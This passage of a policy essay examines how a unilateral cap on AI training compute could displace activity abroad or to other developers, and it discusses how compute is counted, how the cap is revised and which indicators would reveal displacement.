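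Companies have already moved training to other countries to get around a rule, although the rule concerned chips. Parekh writes that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3. Before the American rule on remote access in November 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that Chinese use of foreign cloud computing would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. After the rule, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

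An American developer could avoid an American cap by training abroad if the cap applied only to training on American soil. About 18% of the world's computing capacity, or 3.1 million H100 equivalents, is outside both the United States and China. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 290,000 H100 equivalents to finish in 100 days. Much of the capacity abroad is busy or in data centres that are too small, but there is probably room for a few such runs. The developer could then bring the finished model home as a file and serve its customers from its existing data centres.

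A cap that followed companies abroad, as the American chip rules do, would close this route. Companies can do much of their work outside the country where they are based. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and finds that Swiss companies are linked to nine, only one of which takes place in Switzerland. It notes that neither being the company's base nor being the place where the work happens is enough to give a government control. The United States is unusual in having both links, since five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI), including data centres in other countries.

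### New data centres

Like a carbon price, a cap on training runs would probably affect new investment more than existing sites, because a finished data centre is expensive to move but a new one can be built anywhere with enough power.

Singapore's experience suggests how quickly relocation can happen. It stopped approving most new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and lifted the pause in 2022. Developers built heavily across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Cheaper land and power would have drawn some of them there anyway, and Chinese companies' demand for rented chips later added to the boom, so nobody can say how much of it the pause caused.

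A training cap should move less investment than a ban on data centres. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on large runs would leave serving customers and running experiments legal. Investors might still build elsewhere if they took the cap as a sign of stricter rules to come, much as the German firms with new foreign affiliates may have been preparing for higher carbon prices.

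There seems to be no well-documented case of a company moving a data centre because of an AI safety rule. Companies mostly cite power, land, tax and distance from customers when they explain where they build data centres. Europe's share of AI computing capacity was already small before the EU AI Act took effect, so that share is poor evidence that the Act drove capacity away.

Threats to leave are also poor evidence of relocation. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI warned that a California AI safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, which would have covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based.

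### Customers and researchers

Switching to a developer outside the cap is the easiest response, since a customer can often do it by changing a few lines of code. Foreign bank branches in Britain replaced about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut, and uncovered AI developers could probably respond at least as strongly if their models were good enough and they had the chips to serve more people. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ranked behind only Opus on one index at launch.

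In June 2026 the United States unintentionally ran a small test of such displacement when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for alternative suppliers, but don't give figures for how many customers left or stayed away. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models, so even good figures might understate the effect of a lasting gap in capability.

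The evidence on researchers is weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The United States did not limit AI training runs in those years, so immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere are more likely explanations. Still, the fall suggests that researchers' destinations can change within a few years.

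A restriction can also lead people to quit the work. After the remote-access rule, a researcher at a Chinese company told reporters that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training. A cap would probably cause fewer people to leave at first, since researchers could still run small experiments and improve algorithms. If governments also limited research, people who wanted to continue would have more reason to move to a country without those limits.

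### Late and withheld releases in the EU

The EU is the best place to look for an effect of AI rules, because companies have repeatedly released products there late.

| Product | Approximate delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 2 months, in 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | 11 months, to March 2025 | Privacy rules on training with users' posts |
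| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 5 months, to April 2025 | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | Withheld from EU companies from September 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, mainly privacy |

None of these delays is good evidence about training thresholds. They all began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and privacy and competition law explain them better. A company could have delayed a release because it expected the AI Act, but the privacy disputes would probably have delayed it anyway.

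They also don't show that training has moved. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so a developer can't avoid its duties by training in Texas instead of Paris. It can avoid them only by keeping the model off the European market. This stops developers from escaping the rule by relocating, but it can leave Europeans with fewer products while the developer carries on as before elsewhere.

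The evidence that EU rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations delay European releases would be stronger if the wait had grown since August 2025 for those models but not for smaller models from the same companies. Privacy and competition law apply to both, so they could not easily explain such a difference.

### When a rule spreads

A rule in a large market can also reduce the regulated activity outside that market's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Companies may follow the EU's rule everywhere because that costs less than maintaining two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the rule's text. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, closely follows the EU's. New York revised its AI safety law in late 2025 to bring it closer to California's.

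Rules on testing and disclosure spread fairly easily to other countries through the companies that follow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, although Meta refused. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, the results are just as useful in America, and it would gain little by skipping the tests there.

A cap would spread less easily this way. If the EU barred models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer could train a smaller model for Europe for about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of a 10²⁶ run, and sell the larger one everywhere else. Making both would cost little compared with giving up the better model worldwide.

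Other governments could still copy a cap. Countries without frontier developers would give up little by doing so, but their caps would cover few additional large training runs. The United States and China would each give up much more, and neither has much reason to accept a cap unless the other does.

A unilateral restriction may even encourage other countries to develop their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal to others, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Countries that depend on American models might react the same way if an American cap held those models back, especially if they had no say in the decision.

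## Designing a training-run limit and watching for displacement

How much activity a training limit displaces depends partly on its wording. Drafters have to decide which computation counts, who is responsible for it, how the threshold changes over time and how to cover developers in other countries.

### What to count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main reasons for regulating by training compute: it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. But "training compute" can mean anything from the compute used in one run to all the compute a company used to develop a model. The table counts the compute of an invented project in three ways.

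| Activity | Operations | Single run | Final model | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training | 1 × 10²⁴ | – | Counts | Counts |
| Writing reusable synthetic text | 2 × 10²⁴ | – | – | Counts |
| Abandoned versions | 3 × 10²⁴ | – | – | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | 20 × 10²⁴ | – | – | Counts |
| Total | | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

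If the limit is 10²⁵, the project is legal under the first two counts and more than three times over the limit under the last.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting the cost and compute of the whole project. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security risks, if the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check.

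They would also exempt open models and datasets that other people give away, because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. This is reasonable for a reporting threshold, but under a cap it would let a developer build on a powerful downloaded model and start its own count at zero. One remedy is a second, lower limit on further training of such models, as in the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Draft EU guidance from 2025 similarly presumed that a business was the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modifications used more than a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then download it.

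In a study also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer the narrower "final model" count. This count includes computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material from the model's current state. Creating that material can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting only the training step would have missed 99.8% of the total.

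However, they leave out material that other developers could reuse, which gives companies a reason to turn inference into reusable training text. They also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that add up to less than 20% of the total, because the two standard ways of estimating a run's compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. About a fifth of R1's compute went to post-training, so the stage that gave it much of its reasoning ability would be close to that 20% cutoff.

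The broad count also has problems. A company may use one piece of research in several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. Erben and colleagues warn that counting the compute of both models when a developer merges two would discourage merging, since the merged model is not twice as capable. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, wants to exclude abandoned versions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funds or employs Casper and all his co-authors, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. For a cap, the broad count seems worth the extra paperwork, because developers would have so much to gain by moving work into uncounted stages.

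Casper and colleagues also propose a separate threshold for cost. Paying people to write training examples takes money but no compute, while having a model write them takes a lot of compute and little money. A developer would find it harder to stay below both limits than below either one alone.

Regulators could also limit inference, to keep developers from replacing training with longer reasoning. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 to cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the running of a system at 10²⁰ operations a second. The inference cap would restrict mass use but would hardly affect a developer seeking a few valuable answers. In the earlier example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per query to replace one trained with 10²⁷. A system running at Aguirre's limit could answer 200 of those queries every second. A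 service with a billion such queries a day would exceed the limit almost 60-fold, but might avoid this by splitting into 60 separate systems. Capping each company's total inference would prevent that, but would penalise any company with a popular product, however harmless.

### Whom to cover

A rule about models has to define when an altered model becomes a new one. Developers update their models often and build several from the same base, so Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead.

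A cap on each developer's total compute would also limit the thousands of trial runs that could speed up algorithmic progress under a cap on single runs. But it would restrict large companies that use their extra compute only to serve customers, and it would give them a reason to split up. Covered firms in the Chinese carbon pilots shifted emissions to sister companies, so the definition of a developer needs to include the whole corporate group. Casper and colleagues would also include separate companies that formally collaborate on a model.

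Data centres are easier to find than training runs, and the leading developers rent most of their computing, so the owners of the machines could check the developers' figures. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that the EU law barely deals with cloud and model platforms, even though these could help monitor risks. Amazon and Microsoft, two large cloud companies, supported the project behind the paper.

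A data centre's owner can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not always what the customer uses them for. Customers can also split a training run between sites, as they might under the American remote-access rule. The best arrangement is probably to make the developer legally responsible for the run's total computing use and require data centres to report their largest customers as a check.

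### Setting and revising the number

A reporting threshold may need to rise over time, while a cap may need to fall. Erben and colleagues want a threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine each one properly. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, because the lower figure would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, as the company's co-founder says, the higher threshold would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier.

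They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example by setting it ten times lower. With the largest runs at roughly 10²⁷, the threshold would again be 10²⁶. This rule would also let one company raise the threshold for everyone else by doing an enormous run.

Better algorithms make each operation permitted under a cap more useful. The table compares a fixed cap with one that falls tenfold every year, showing how much effective compute each would allow after two years as a multiple of what it allowed at the start.

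| Yearly gain from algorithms | Fixed cap | Cap cut tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 | 0.09 |
| 10-fold | 100 | 1 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 | 36 |

A schedule of cuts to the cap holds capability steady only if the drafters guess the rate of progress correctly. Its advantage is that it gives companies notice, which helped manufacturers replace CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. With AI, notice could backfire, because a developer that knows the cap will fall in January has a reason to finish its largest legal run in December and can keep using the model afterwards.

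A regulator that reviews its cap on training compute can correct wrong guesses if it acts quickly. The American government took 17 months to respond to the H20 chip. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a cap left unchanged for that long would end up allowing about 26 times as much effective compute as when it was set. With the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend, the increase between reviews would be about threefold.

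Unpredictable changes to the cap cost developers money. If a company is about to spend $140 million on a run of 10²⁶ operations and sees a one in ten chance that a new cap will make the run illegal before it ends, its expected loss is $14 million. Regulators could avoid most of that loss by applying the cap that was in force when the developer committed its chips, typically three to four weeks before training begins. Companies planning data centres years ahead would still face some uncertainty.

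For a cap meant to prevent severe harm, updating too slowly therefore looks like the worse mistake. A little unpredictability may even help. Erben and colleagues note that a developer using a technique outside the current definition can't be sure the definition will still exclude it when the model is ready for release.

### The EU's power to designate models

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ on its own initiative or after an alert backed by at least a simple majority of a scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The criteria include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools. For models behind AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. If a model is above 10²⁵, its provider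 has to prove that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any such designation. The threshold is still 10²⁵, although the law obliges the Commission to adjust it when technology requires. According to press reports in February, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), an internal plan tentatively scheduled a revision for 2026, but the Commission had put off defining the designation criteria in more detail. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

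This is weak evidence that designation doesn't work. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since August 2026, and the most capable models may exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which would leave it little reason to designate others. But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

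Designation also requires a way to measure capability. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining varied benchmarks into a single score. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that regulators still depend partly on the companies' own views of what "safe" means and when a test is conclusive. A developer might also withhold a model's test scores to avoid designation. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, designation can supplement a cap on training but can't replace it.

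### Bringing in other countries

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an agreement between countries, since almost universal membership left CFC producers with nowhere useful to move. Reciprocity between bank regulators has a similar effect on a smaller scale. But relying on agreement alone is risky, because a country can prepare while it is a member and then leave. Japan built cruisers to the treaty limit, then left the treaties and fitted bigger guns. A country could similarly build data centres and train researchers while it belonged to an AI agreement, and start a forbidden run soon after leaving.

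A large market can instead make compliance a condition of selling there. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be €1.5 billion. A much better model may be worth more than that, so losing access to the market could be the stronger threat.

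The bank evidence partly supports this approach, because foreign lending rose after countries tightened capital rules for lenders but did not rise significantly after they tightened rules on the loans themselves. California's electricity imports count against it, because power companies could send California their clean power and sell the dirty power elsewhere. Border carbon charges have the same weakness. A developer could similarly sell a small model in the EU and a forbidden one everywhere else. Market access also gives a government little leverage over a model that its developer uses only in-house.

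Controlling the supply of chips can restrict developers that want neither a treaty nor European customers. The evidence that this works is mixed. The 2022 chip rule left the H800 on sale, which was almost as good for training as the banned chip. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese buyer needed nearly seven H20s to match the raw speed of one H100. Supply controls also work slowly, because a country that refuses to join keeps the chips it already has.

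### A baseline and five indicators

Governments need a baseline from before developers start to react, which can be well before a rule takes effect. Huawei stocked up on memory after plans for an American restriction leaked, so the baseline should end before anyone publishes or leaks a proposed number. Because most developers keep their training compute secret, a government would first have to make them report it, with a reporting threshold well below the planned cap. If the cap were 10²⁵ operations, for example, it could require reports for runs of 10²⁴ or more.

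| Channel | Indicator | Reading that suggests displacement | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs below the line | Number of runs between half the cap and the cap | A jump after the announcement | The drafters put the line just above existing models |
| More inference | Operations per task, on fixed tasks | A rise mainly at capped developers | New reasoning methods |
| Better algorithms | Capability per unit of training compute | Faster gains than before the cap | AI systems doing more research |
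| Another country | New large data centres abroad | More than developers had planned | Cheaper power or land |
| Another developer | Uncovered developers' market share | A rise mainly on hard tasks | Lower prices |

Suppose 12 training runs a year fell just below the compute limit before it took effect, and 30 do afterwards. If runs are independent, a count of 12 would typically vary by only three or four by chance, so the limit has probably changed behaviour. But a developer that shrinks a planned run to fit under the limit has complied with it. The increase is evidence of displacement only if those developers also merge their models, train one model on another's outputs, or otherwise regain the capability they gave up.

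Regulators should measure inference in operations instead of dollars. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that inference prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so a developer could use far more computation per task while spending less. Developers well below the cap are a useful comparison group, because they would also adopt new reasoning methods but have no reason to work around the cap.

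A jump in capability per unit of training compute could also mean that a developer is hiding compute. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They also suggest a register of large computing clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 H100s about a month, so the register would have to include clusters of that size. If the developer isn't hiding compute, the type of research that has advanced may help show whether the cap or AI researchers caused the jump. A cap should shift effort towards methods that work in runs below the limit, while AI researchers would probably speed up work of every kind.

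The other two indicators need similar comparisons. Cheap power attracts data centres of all kinds, whereas a training cap should mostly move the large linked clusters suited to big runs. A low price wins customers for both easy and hard tasks, but a cap should make developers lose the most customers on tasks where their models have fallen behind.

These readings come in different units, so nobody can add them up into one displacement rate. Governments should decide beforehand which readings would lead them to revise the rule, because supporters and opponents will explain the readings differently once they have them.

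### Whether a leaky limit is worth having

Supporters of a leaky limit can argue that it gains time and that getting round it takes extra money and effort. The Washington Naval Treaty leaked, but new American cruisers replaced well under half of the tonnage the country gave up. Even if a cap only delays a dangerous capability, governments could use the time to negotiate and researchers could use it to improve safeguards.

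The benefit of the delay depends on what people do with it and how the cap ends. If a government lifts a cap after two years in which algorithms improved tenfold a year, a run using as much computing power as the largest one before the cap would have 100 times as much effective compute. Developers could then make much of the delayed progress in one step. Raising the cap in stages would make this less abrupt.

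Critics object that a leaky limit mainly burdens those who comply. This matters most if the developers who escape it are also less careful. Nobody has measured how much more harm those developers would do, but suppose each unit of work that moves to them does twice as much harm as the work it replaces. The limit then does net harm if more than 50% of the activity moves. The earlier forecasts for an American cap ranged from 22% to 58%, so the displaced work would offset 44% to 116% of the harm the cap prevents. At the high end, the cap would do slightly more harm than good. If every country except China joined, the offset would be 18% to 66%, and the cap would still reduce harm.

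The objection is much weaker against a reporting threshold, because the extra duties cost little compared with a large run, and few developers would move abroad or retrain a model to avoid them.

The displacement objection to a unilateral cap on training runs is strongest when the main danger is a single very capable model. The cap may gain only a few months before a developer it doesn't cover takes the lead, perhaps with weaker safeguards.
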